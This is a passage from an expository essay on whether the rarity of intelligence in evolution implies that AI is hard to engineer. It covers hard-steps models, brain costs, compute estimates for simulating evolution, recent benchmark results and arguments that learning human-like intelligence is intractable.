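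The first lineage to pass a step can also prevent others from following. It may occupy the available niche, as humans may have done, or destroy the conditions that made the step possible. Life probably began in an atmosphere with almost no oxygen, and organisms later added large amounts of it, so life could hardly begin the same way again.

Mills and colleagues accept that the five most popular candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the hard-steps model predicts, and they don't claim to have disproved the model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which the last two steps had to wait for oxygen and for land vertebrates. This made faster rates more probable, but over 60 percent of the probability remained on rates that gave intelligence less than a one in a trillion chance. The dates can't exclude slow rates, so this result shows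 that extreme difficulty remains possible but does little to answer Mills and colleagues.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two views. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen evolved about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and eukaryotes took another billion years or more to transform the planet. Watson adds these delays, Δ, to the expected date of the last of *n* hard steps in a habitable period *T*:

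expected date = (*nT* + Δ) / (*n* + 1)

If *T* is 5.7 billion years and humans appeared four fifths of the way through, the best fit without delays is four steps. With 1.5 billion years of delay, the best fit is between two and three steps. Watson proposes as steps oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, probably the origin of eukaryotes, and the combination of traits that separates humans from their closest relatives.

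If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is a hard step, astronomers will almost certainly not find a planet with an atmosphere like ours, but if there are no hard steps, most planets that stay habitable long enough should develop one. Finding oxygen together with a gas such as methane would be strong evidence against Watson's version. Oxygen alone would not be enough, because it can build up without life.

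### What a long wait can mean

Watson counts human intelligence as an unlikely step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. This is a fair objection to explaining the whole delay by oxygen. But a large brain is also hard to support without a warm body and long parental care, and in the branch of birds that includes crows and parrots, such care became the norm only about 65 million years ago. The payoff from a large brain may therefore have been too low for much of that time.

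Carter's model gives each step a single rate, so it can't distinguish a step that is unlikely because the required variants rarely arise from one that is unlikely because they offer little fitness payoff. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the energy needs of large brains and the parental care they require could make the transition to intelligence even less likely. In that case, some of the improbability they estimate would be due to low payoff.

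If the hard steps were the origins of photosynthesis and complex cells, they help explain why intelligence may be rare among planets but provide almost no evidence about how hard it is to design a mind. The exception would be an early hard step that produced an unusually extensible nervous system, a possibility Shulman also raises about the ancestor of the cleverer animals. Because the total number of hard steps is limited, each one in early cells also leaves fewer for the evolution of brains.

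Evidence from timing can also fail to reveal a difficulty that causes no delay. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but nearly always in a form that can't be extended to human-level intelligence. The first kind takes over the niches that a better kind would have needed, and the planet never produces a civilisation. On the few planets that start with a good design, intelligence would arrive on the same schedule as if good designs were common.

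## Which costs and difficulties reach an engineer

People have long cited the evolution of intelligence as a reason to expect AI. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it. He thought intelligent animals should give us the same confidence about intelligent machines. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence without any miracle, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

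Chalmers's second premise combines several assumptions, which Shulman and Bostrom separate in what they call the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

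Shulman and Bostrom consider the first premise well established and are willing to grant the fourth. Most of their paper is about the second, which observation selection effects put in doubt. They say the third needs evidence from outside evolution, such as evidence that AI researchers are good at finding new methods. But anyone with enough such evidence would no longer need the argument, because they could expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution.

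Even if intelligence is rare because it was hard to evolve, it might not be hard to engineer, so its rarity isn't necessarily a warning to AI builders.

### Does difficulty carry over?

Wheels are the standard example of something hard to evolve but easy to build. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that freely rotating wheels are very efficient, and that one turns inside ATP synthase, the molecule that makes the cell's fuel. But they evolved only a handful of times, because useful intermediate forms are rare. An engineer doesn't need the intermediate forms to be useful, because an engineer can plan the whole wheel before making any of it.

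Animals also routinely do things that engineers find hard. A mouse can heal a cut and grow its young from ordinary food. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2013 that engineers had not built a machine that could fully reproduce itself, though he thought the origin of self-replication might have been a hard step for evolution too.

He still expects engineering to be easier than evolution at every stage, because natural selection is slow and has no foresight. A gene that gives a 3 percent advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. *Evolution is dumb and slow right* objects that evolution is more than random mutation. Bacteria, for instance, can take up DNA that already works in other bacteria. Engineers also reuse working parts, so this only narrows their advantage.

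Yudkowsky argues that a problem evolution solved after 10^100 tries can't be very hard in an absolute sense. This doesn't follow if evolution found the solution by luck. If only one of 10^100 combinations works and the failures give no hints, an engineer can't search them any better than evolution can.

An engineer can study a finished brain. Yudkowsky suggests that people could reverse-engineer mice if they got stuck, and Shulman makes a similar point about human brains in a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. In the 2000s, Shulman regarded neuroscience as a fallback in case AI researchers couldn't find the right algorithms. Brains help only if people can work out from the tissue what matters, but they still give an engineer far more to go on than natural selection had.

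Yudkowsky also uses evolutionary timing to compare stages of engineering. Evolution took far longer to get from the first animals to *Homo erectus* than from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. He would therefore be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach our level. This inference is reasonable if the AI resembles an animal's mind, but less convincing if engineers reach the first level by some other route, much as they achieved strong chess play with programs that can do little else.

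### What happens to the costs

If the costs of a brain explain why intelligence is rare, its rarity is weaker evidence that intelligence is hard to design, as in the earlier probability example. Whether those costs are also a problem for engineers depends on what replaces them in an engineered system.

An engineer pays for energy as electricity. A human brain uses 300 to 375 kilocalories a day, or about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, which would cost 4 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An ape has to get that energy from food every day, even in the leanest month of the year. A company can buy more electricity, or switch its computers off without losing what a system has learned.

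A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, though Neanderthals' large brains suggest our ancestors had not quite reached the limit. Engineers don't face this limit and can spread a system over many machines, although signals take time to travel between them.

An animal with a growing brain also needs others to feed it until it can feed itself. Similarly, an AI system brings in no income during training, so investors have to fund it. Their capital is limited, but it can come from thousands of people, while a young ape depends mainly on its mother.

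Slow reproduction almost disappears as a problem. Every child has to learn to speak, but a developer can train one system and copy it. If training costs T, the developer runs n copies and each copy costs R to run, then

cost per copy = T/n + R

If training costs $1 billion, that comes to $1 million per copy for 1,000 copies and $1,000 per copy for a million. Shulman notes that software can be copied freely but that spending on hardware still matters. Copying therefore spreads the training cost over more copies, but each copy still costs money to run.

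The biggest difference between animals and machines is probably that an animal can die before it uses what it has learned. In the interview with Patel, Shulman considers a small mammal with a 50 percent chance of dying every few months. If the interval is three months, its chance of surviving for 30 months is 2^−10, or one in 1,024. A mammal that spent those 30 months learning would almost certainly die first. A training run that lasts ten times as long costs only about ten times as much, and if a machine fails, engineers can restart from a saved copy.

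The economist Arthur Robson applied the same reasoning to humans in a paper that Econlib (2005) quotes. If our ancestors had died at the rate chimpanzees do, hunter-gatherers could never have recovered what they invested in their children. Econlib compares these parents to a firm that gives out free samples because it expects to stay in business long enough to earn the money back.

Companies can also fail before an investment pays off. If a rival has a 50 percent chance each year of making a planned system obsolete, a four-year project has only a one in 16 chance of finishing in time. This problem is milder for engineers than for animals, because engineers can take what they learned to their next project, while most of what an animal has learned dies with it.

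### The part of low payoff that carries over

Fitness payoff depends on more than the costs. Yudkowsky points out that a larger brain increases fitness in two steps. The extra tissue has to increase ability, and the extra ability has to increase the number of descendants. He gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who was famous for his intelligence but had only one child. With the costs included, the calculation for an animal is

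net payoff = (ability gained × offspring gained per unit of ability) − offspring lost to the brain's costs

and for an AI developer it is

net return = (ability gained × income gained per unit of ability) − money spent on computing

Only the ability gained from added size could be similar in brains and computers. Engineers have little reason to worry if large brains are rare because greater ability seldom leads to more offspring. But if the reason is that extra tissue adds little ability, making a computer larger may also add little.

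Shulman makes a rough estimate from brain scans, which show a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 between brain size and cognitive ability among living people. He treats a doubling of brain size as an increase of about eight standard deviations, which at a correlation of 0.25 would raise ability by two. The doubling would also raise the brain's share of the body's energy from about 20 to 40 percent. A hunter-gatherer might benefit more from using that extra energy for the immune system, or for muscles that can throw a spear harder.

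An increase of two standard deviations would lift an average person above about 98 percent of the population. A company would probably accept doubling a small electricity bill to get this, so the change could be well worth making for an engineer even if it would not be for an ape. The estimate is very uncertain because it extends a weak correlation far beyond the range of human brain sizes. Yudkowsky also warns that childhood nutrition and parasites may affect both brain size and test scores.

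Shulman thinks most animals have small brains because larger ones have a low payoff, but that our ancestors entered a niche where language, technology and teaching kept making a large brain and a long childhood more valuable. Other primates discover useful techniques but easily lose them. Even some small human groups have lost skills, as when the people of Tasmania lost some of their fishing techniques. Once our ancestors gained knowledge faster than they lost it, each child had more to learn, and a better brain became more useful.

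Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs*, likewise argues that human capabilities rose suddenly for reasons specific to evolution, and so doesn't expect AI to repeat the jump. Developers can train a system from the start on the writing of many generations, whereas our ancestors first had to evolve the ability to pass knowledge on.

Shulman follows Herculano-Houzel in regarding the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. If he is right, extra brain tissue could have made many animals more able, but the gain in fitness would have been too small to justify it. This would be encouraging for engineers.

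Yudkowsky disagrees about scale. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, he argues, so if australopiths had only needed bigger brains, the change should not have taken so long. He also argues from energy use. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If further thinking brought little benefit, the brain should then shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew, so he infers that better algorithms had made extra brain tissue more valuable.

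Hominin brains might also have grown without any change in their algorithms, because shared care made them easier to support or culture made them more useful. The slow growth of australopith brains is therefore weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. If he is right, engineers need better algorithms as well as more computing power. But he doesn't expect the step from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence to be especially hard, because natural selection made it in a few hundred thousand generations.

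### What happens to the difficulties

A shortage of working designs is the only difficulty an engineer faces in full, because changing the search method does little to help. Existing brains may provide clues, but the engineer still has to find a design that works on a computer.

Fitness valleys are a smaller problem for an engineer, whose intermediate versions don't have to survive. An engineer can also add several interdependent parts at once, while natural selection may have to add them one after another. As Yudkowsky explains, if gene B helps only animals that have gene A, selection can't favour B much until A is common. If gene C needs both, selection can't favour it much until both are common.

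Engineers lose some of this advantage when they rely on an automatic process that makes small improvements, because such a process can get stuck too. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes two levels of design. When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm repeatedly edits an inner one, which plays the game. In the evolution of the brain, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the way the brain works was the inner one.

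The brain also learns during its lifetime. Byrnes expects people to design an algorithm that learns this way, rather than find one through automated search. If he is right, the number of generations that natural selection needed is a poor guide to how long engineers will take. The comparison with evolution is more useful when researchers use automated search to design parts of AI systems, as they sometimes do.

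Natural selection also had to work on many traits besides intelligence, whereas an engineer can choose the versions of a program that reason best. Shulman notes that harmful mutations build up in every generation and that selection removes them faster the more they reduce fitness. If malaria kills more people than slow thinking does, selection will remove mutations that weaken resistance to malaria before those that slightly impair the brain. Shulman and Bostrom add that parasites and immune systems keep evolving in response to each other, which takes up selection pressure without making anyone more intelligent.

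*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying that chimpanzee evolution was not primarily selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. That chimpanzees can't do science is therefore weak evidence that it is hard to turn an ape's mind into a scientist's, because there had been little selection for scientific ability.

According to *Changing selection pressures argument*, Christiano argues that AI will improve gradually because developers will favour useful abilities all along. In his account, human progress looked sudden because evolution began to favour scientific ability or cultural learning late. Someone replying in the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* accepts that simple changes probably made the difference in humans, but asks whether developers would find them. This is a good objection, because favouring useful abilities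 from the start avoids evolution's delay but doesn't make good designs more common. A developer who wants a more useful system may still not know which change would produce one.

### How the costs can come back

Engineers have budgets and will stop if the returns are too low. Yudkowsky calls this possibility an "intelligence fizzle", though he doesn't expect it. Each gain in ability might require a much larger increase in computing power than the last, until better AIs cost more than human workers and nobody has a reason to build them.

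In the interview with Patel, Shulman explains how progress could stall even without such a steep rise in costs. Spending on AI was growing much faster than the economy, partly because companies were moving money and researchers from other fields, which they can do only once. If that increase didn't produce systems that were capable enough, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy. At 2 percent a year, spending would take 35 years to double.

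A low payoff can keep engineers from building intelligence, just as it can keep animals from evolving it. But the engineer's payoff is money, and an animal's fitness is poor evidence of how much money intelligence would earn. For example, software can sell for a high price even though being able to write it wouldn't help a mouse have more young.

High costs can also be a sign that something is hard to design, as mammals' neurons suggest. An engineer's first working design may be even less efficient than a brain.

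| Energy use compared with a human brain | Electricity per day | Cost at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| A third | 0.13 kilowatt-hours | About 1 cent |
| The same | 0.4 kilowatt-hours | 4 cents |
| 1,000 times | 400 kilowatt-hours | $40 |
| 1 million times | 400,000 kilowatt-hours | $40,000 |

The first row corresponds to the saving per neuron in pigeons. A saving that large could matter a lot to an ape, but it is worth only about 3 cents a day to an engineer. A machine that used 1,000 times as much energy as a brain could still be cheaper than a human worker in a rich country. At a million times, most uses would be too expensive, and the engineer would have to find a more efficient design. So the known inefficiency of mammalian brains should not worry engineers much, but their own designs may be far less efficient than a brain.

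Engineers also have far less time than evolution, which has had more than half a billion years to improve nervous systems. Natural selection tested animals in the real world, which Shulman and Bostrom note was available "for free", while an engineer would have to pay for the computing to simulate an equally realistic environment. They doubt that so much realism is necessary, and think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

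To design such an environment, however, the engineer needs a way to measure reasoning. Natural selection worked without one, because animals that reasoned badly about things that mattered left fewer descendants. A developer who picks the programs with the best test scores may get programs that are good at little besides the tests.

Like evolution, engineers could get stuck with an early design that can't be extended. If it works well enough to attract most of the money and researchers, little may be left for the alternatives. Shulman and Bostrom consider this conceivable, but think people are better than evolution at changing to a new approach. A company can return to an idea that others gave up decades ago, but a lineage can't restart from an ancestor's nervous system.

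## What building AI systems has shown

Trying to build intelligence is the most direct way to find out how hard it is to design. If workable designs were so rare that no search could find them, decades of effort by AI researchers should have produced very little. But today's AI systems learn from what people have written, so engineers have had help that wasn't available when intelligence first evolved.

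### What current systems can do

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based computer games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, explains that players must work out how each game behaves and what its goal is. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent.

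Astra scored much higher, 99.9 percent, in a different set-up. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes a system chooses to write, while this one also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard set-up. The fair comparison is between that 7.8 percent and Astra's 62.7 percent in the standard set-up. Still, changing how memory worked raised the same trained model's score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, so some apparent limits of AI systems may be easy to fix.

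ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as a human baseline. With its hidden reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96 percent of levels. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike most real problems, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

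METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports another measure, which is closer to paid work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses over a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each takes a human expert. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. That is a more than 250-fold increase in about three years. The estimates don't seem to depend much on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a new set of tasks, the results generally fell within the old margins of error.

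METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can no longer measure how much the best systems are improving. A system with a 16-hour horizon also fails half the time on tasks of that length. Software is a favourable subject for AI, because there is a lot of code to learn from and a computer can often check whether a program works.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubt that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts such objections by the kind of limit they propose. He reads LeCun as arguing that human-level language requires a model of how the world works, which language models lack. A large enough network could probably represent such a model, so Guerzhoy thinks the main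 question is whether it can learn one from text. He classes Marcus's objections as stronger claims, that these networks can't represent what human language requires or that producing it would take too much computing.

Astra's notes on the games are some evidence against LeCun's objection. Astra used a compact notation of its own to record where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do. This amounts to a model of a world, though a very small and predictable one. If LeCun is still right, engineers have put most of their money into a design that can't be extended, but another design, such as the one he has proposed, might work. His objection is therefore a reason to doubt language models, but not to think that intelligence is hard to design in general.

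### How much computing it took

Besides arguing from the difficulty of the problem, one could argue that engineers will be able to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing this would take if the computer had to simulate every nervous system over a billion years of evolution and finish within one year:

- About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they have 10^24 between them. Allowing ten times as many for all animals together gives 10^25.
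- To fit a billion years into one, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. That is equivalent to simulating 10^34 neurons at normal speed.
- A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. The most detailed models need up to about 10^10, and models that treat many neurons together need only one to ten per neuron.

Shulman and Bostrom's result is 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure follows from these inputs, but the lower one seems to be a thousand times too small, since 10^34 neurons at one operation per second each need 10^34 operations per second. Over a year, or about 32 million seconds, the published range comes to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations.

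Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, had published estimates for training AI systems of up to about 5 × 10^26 operations by September 2025. This is roughly 12 orders of magnitude below the low end of the published range, and 15 below the corrected one. Developers may well have used more since then, but a training run 100 times as large would still be about 10 orders of magnitude below the low end of the published range.

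| What the computing covers | Operations in all |
|---|---|
| One human brain for 20 years, with simple model neurons | 5 × 10^22 |
| Largest AI training run in Epoch AI's estimates, September 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |
| All hominin brains for 4 million years, with simple model neurons | At most about 10^35 |
| All nervous systems for a billion years, published low end | 3 × 10^38 |
| The same, with the low end corrected | 3 × 10^41 |
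| The same, published high end | 3 × 10^51 |

The hominin figure assumes a constant population of 10 million with 100 billion neurons each, which Shulman and Bostrom treat as upper limits for humans before farming. Even so, hominins would have only one in 10 million of the neurons alive at any time, so nearly all of the computing in the estimate is for other animals.

That is one reason to treat the range as an upper bound. Natural selection was also acting on many traits besides intelligence, and an engineer could probably test how well a simulated animal reasons without simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom write that avoiding such inefficiencies could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures.

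The bound holds only if evolution didn't need unusual luck. If intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a trillion, engineers who copied evolution might have to rerun it about a trillion times. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings.

A training run is in some ways more like a lifetime of learning than like evolution, because it teaches one network whose design people have already chosen. The figure for its computing therefore omits the failed experiments and the researchers' thinking. The largest run used about 9,000 times as much computing as simulating 20 years of a human brain with simple model neurons, but only about eight times as much if each neuron takes 1.2 million operations per second, as in an electrically realistic model.

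Even with these reservations, the gap of 12 or more orders of magnitude is good evidence that building systems that can program and solve unfamiliar puzzles takes far less computation than evolution used. Much of the progress has come from training similar networks on a larger scale, and the human brain may likewise be largely an enlarged primate brain. But the networks need less computation partly because of the data they learn from.

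### What the systems inherit from us

*The New Associationism* (2026) argues that supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that come with the right answer, is central to modern AI. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and the right answer is the word that actually comes next. Because people wrote the text, it contains the results of human intelligence, including explanations, plans, proofs and corrected mistakes. So a system that learns to reason from this text doesn't show that reasoning is easy to find without such examples.

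Children also learn from other people, so the fact that AI systems learn from human text does not make their abilities trivial to produce. An ape raised in a human family hears much the same talk as a child but never learns to hold a conversation. Engineers have found a kind of network that can learn from human culture in ways an ape can't, at least when it is trained on vastly more language. But our ancestors also had to create that culture, with nobody more intelligent to learn from.

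Access to human text weakens the evidence that intelligence is easy to find from scratch, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Someone might start with even odds that it is easy or hard, and give engineers with human text a 0.95 chance of getting this far if it is easy and a 0.6 chance if it is hard, because the text makes up for much of what a poor design lacks. The engineers' success would then raise the probability of "easy" only to 0.95/1.55, or about 0.61. Success without any human examples would raise it to 0.95, if the chance of that success were still 0.95 under "easy" but only 0.05 under "hard". The confound therefore matters most if human text would have been enough to make up for a poor design.

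Systems that learn partly from their own attempts provide a better test. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaProof, which practises by trying to prove mathematical statements while a program called Lean checks its proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and another system solved a fourth, for a combined score equal to a silver medallist's. Practice with checked proofs can evidently produce strong mathematical ability. However, AlphaProof practised on millions of problems that software had translated from ordinary mathematical language, whereas natural selection worked without prepared exercises.

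AI systems have also found results that people had not. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that if you place *n* points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. According to *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro*, an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and an agent based on Claude Mythos then found a different disproof. At the largest amount of computing OpenAI reported, its model succeeded in 48 percent of attempts, but OpenAI has not disclosed what that amount was. Outsiders can't repeat either run, because neither system is public.

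These systems can't have copied the answer from a text, since nobody had written it. But they learned centuries of mathematical methods from texts, as any human mathematician does. The disproofs are therefore good evidence that AI can extend what people know, but much weaker evidence that it could have developed mathematics from nothing.

Besides writing the text, people prepare AI models' data, give feedback during training, check the output and correct mistakes. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* objects that companies present the models as autonomous despite this help. It suggests that the models need it because current computing theory differs from the way living things compute. The models do need this help, but that doesn't establish the explanation, because children also get years of feedback and correction.

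Children and AI systems differ more clearly in how much data they learn from. SciLogs' *The Paradox of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a 2024 panel discussion, listed learning from a few examples among the things toddlers do better than AI. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 73 million in ten years, while developers train large language models on trillions.

Once trained, Astra learned new games in about half as many actions as people needed. A system can therefore need an enormous amount of data at first and still learn some new tasks quickly. Half a billion years of selection may have given people a similar advantage, by giving the brain a structure that makes the world easier to learn about. In that case, a fair comparison would count that selection as part of the data behind a child's abilities, along with what the child has seen and heard.

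Alternatively, the brain may use a better method of learning that engineers have not found. Engineers can do without it as long as data and electricity are cheap, but an animal can't, because hearing a trillion words at 20,000 a day would take about 137,000 years. A design that needs so much experience would have been useless to our ancestors even if a mutation had produced it. The success of language models is therefore evidence that workable designs exist for engineers, but it is little evidence of how many designs work within an animal's lifetime.

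### Is human-like AI mathematically out of reach?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that the computing it requires grows impossibly fast as situations become more complex. If they are right, intelligence is so hard to design that no amount of engineering skill will be enough, at least when the method is to learn it from examples of human behaviour.

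They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She needs a program of limited length that meets a modest standard:

chance of a human-like response ≥ (number of human-like responses ÷ number of possible responses) + ε

Here ε is a small margin, so the program only has to do somewhat better than picking responses at random. Her method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

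The proof connects her task to a puzzle about strings of zeros and ones, each with a label of zero or one. Either a short program can predict every label, or no short program does appreciably better than guessing, and the puzzle is to find out which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that worked on any data, she could run it on some of the strings and test the resulting program on others. Success would show that the labels are predictable. But computer scientists have shown that this puzzle is intractable under standard assumptions, so she can't have such a method.

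van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which may look human-like but are not. They also argue that the performance of current systems can't scale up to the human level. The large improvements on ARC-AGI-3 and METR's tasks since then count against that prediction if the tests measure the relevant abilities. Someone who accepts the proof could answer that doing well on tests isn't the same as thinking like a person.

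The proof has a more serious problem. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that the proof requires a method that works on arbitrary data, while Dr. Ingenia needs one that works on human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured; chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof shows only that some patterns can't be learned efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

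Guerzhoy illustrates the error by applying the proof to recognising objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, instead of to human-like intelligence. The proof would then imply that no computer can feasibly learn this task, but neural networks had learned it by 2012. I find no flaw in this reply that would make the original proof valid.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour in mathematical terms, then show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn, even allowing for a learning method's built-in assumptions, or inductive biases. Convolutional networks, for instance, seem to learn well from photographs because their structure suits natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find suitable biases for general intelligence, but knows of no proof that we can't. How hard intelligence is to design depends on how rare such biases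 are.

Even if someone repaired the proof, it would do little to explain why intelligence is rare among animals. Dr. Ingenia has to imitate recorded human behaviour, while natural selection had no humans to imitate and kept whatever helped animals leave descendants. *Automating the practice of science* (2025) makes a similar point about engineers, noting that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings and that language models write coherent sentences although nobody fully understands how people produce language.

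In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy considers what it would mean for evolution if producing creatures with human-level language were intractable. Since a physical process on Earth did produce them, either the origin of humans was an exponentially unlikely event, and an observation selection effect may hide from us how unlikely it was, or problems that seem intractable have fast solutions. Most computer scientists reject the second possibility, known as P = NP, though nobody has disproved it. Guerzhoy finds P = NP easier to believe than such an unlikely event.

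That preference is questionable, because under the self-sampling assumption our existence is not evidence against extreme luck. But the choice arises only for people who think evolution's actual task was intractable. A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that matter, as recognizing photographs turned out to be.
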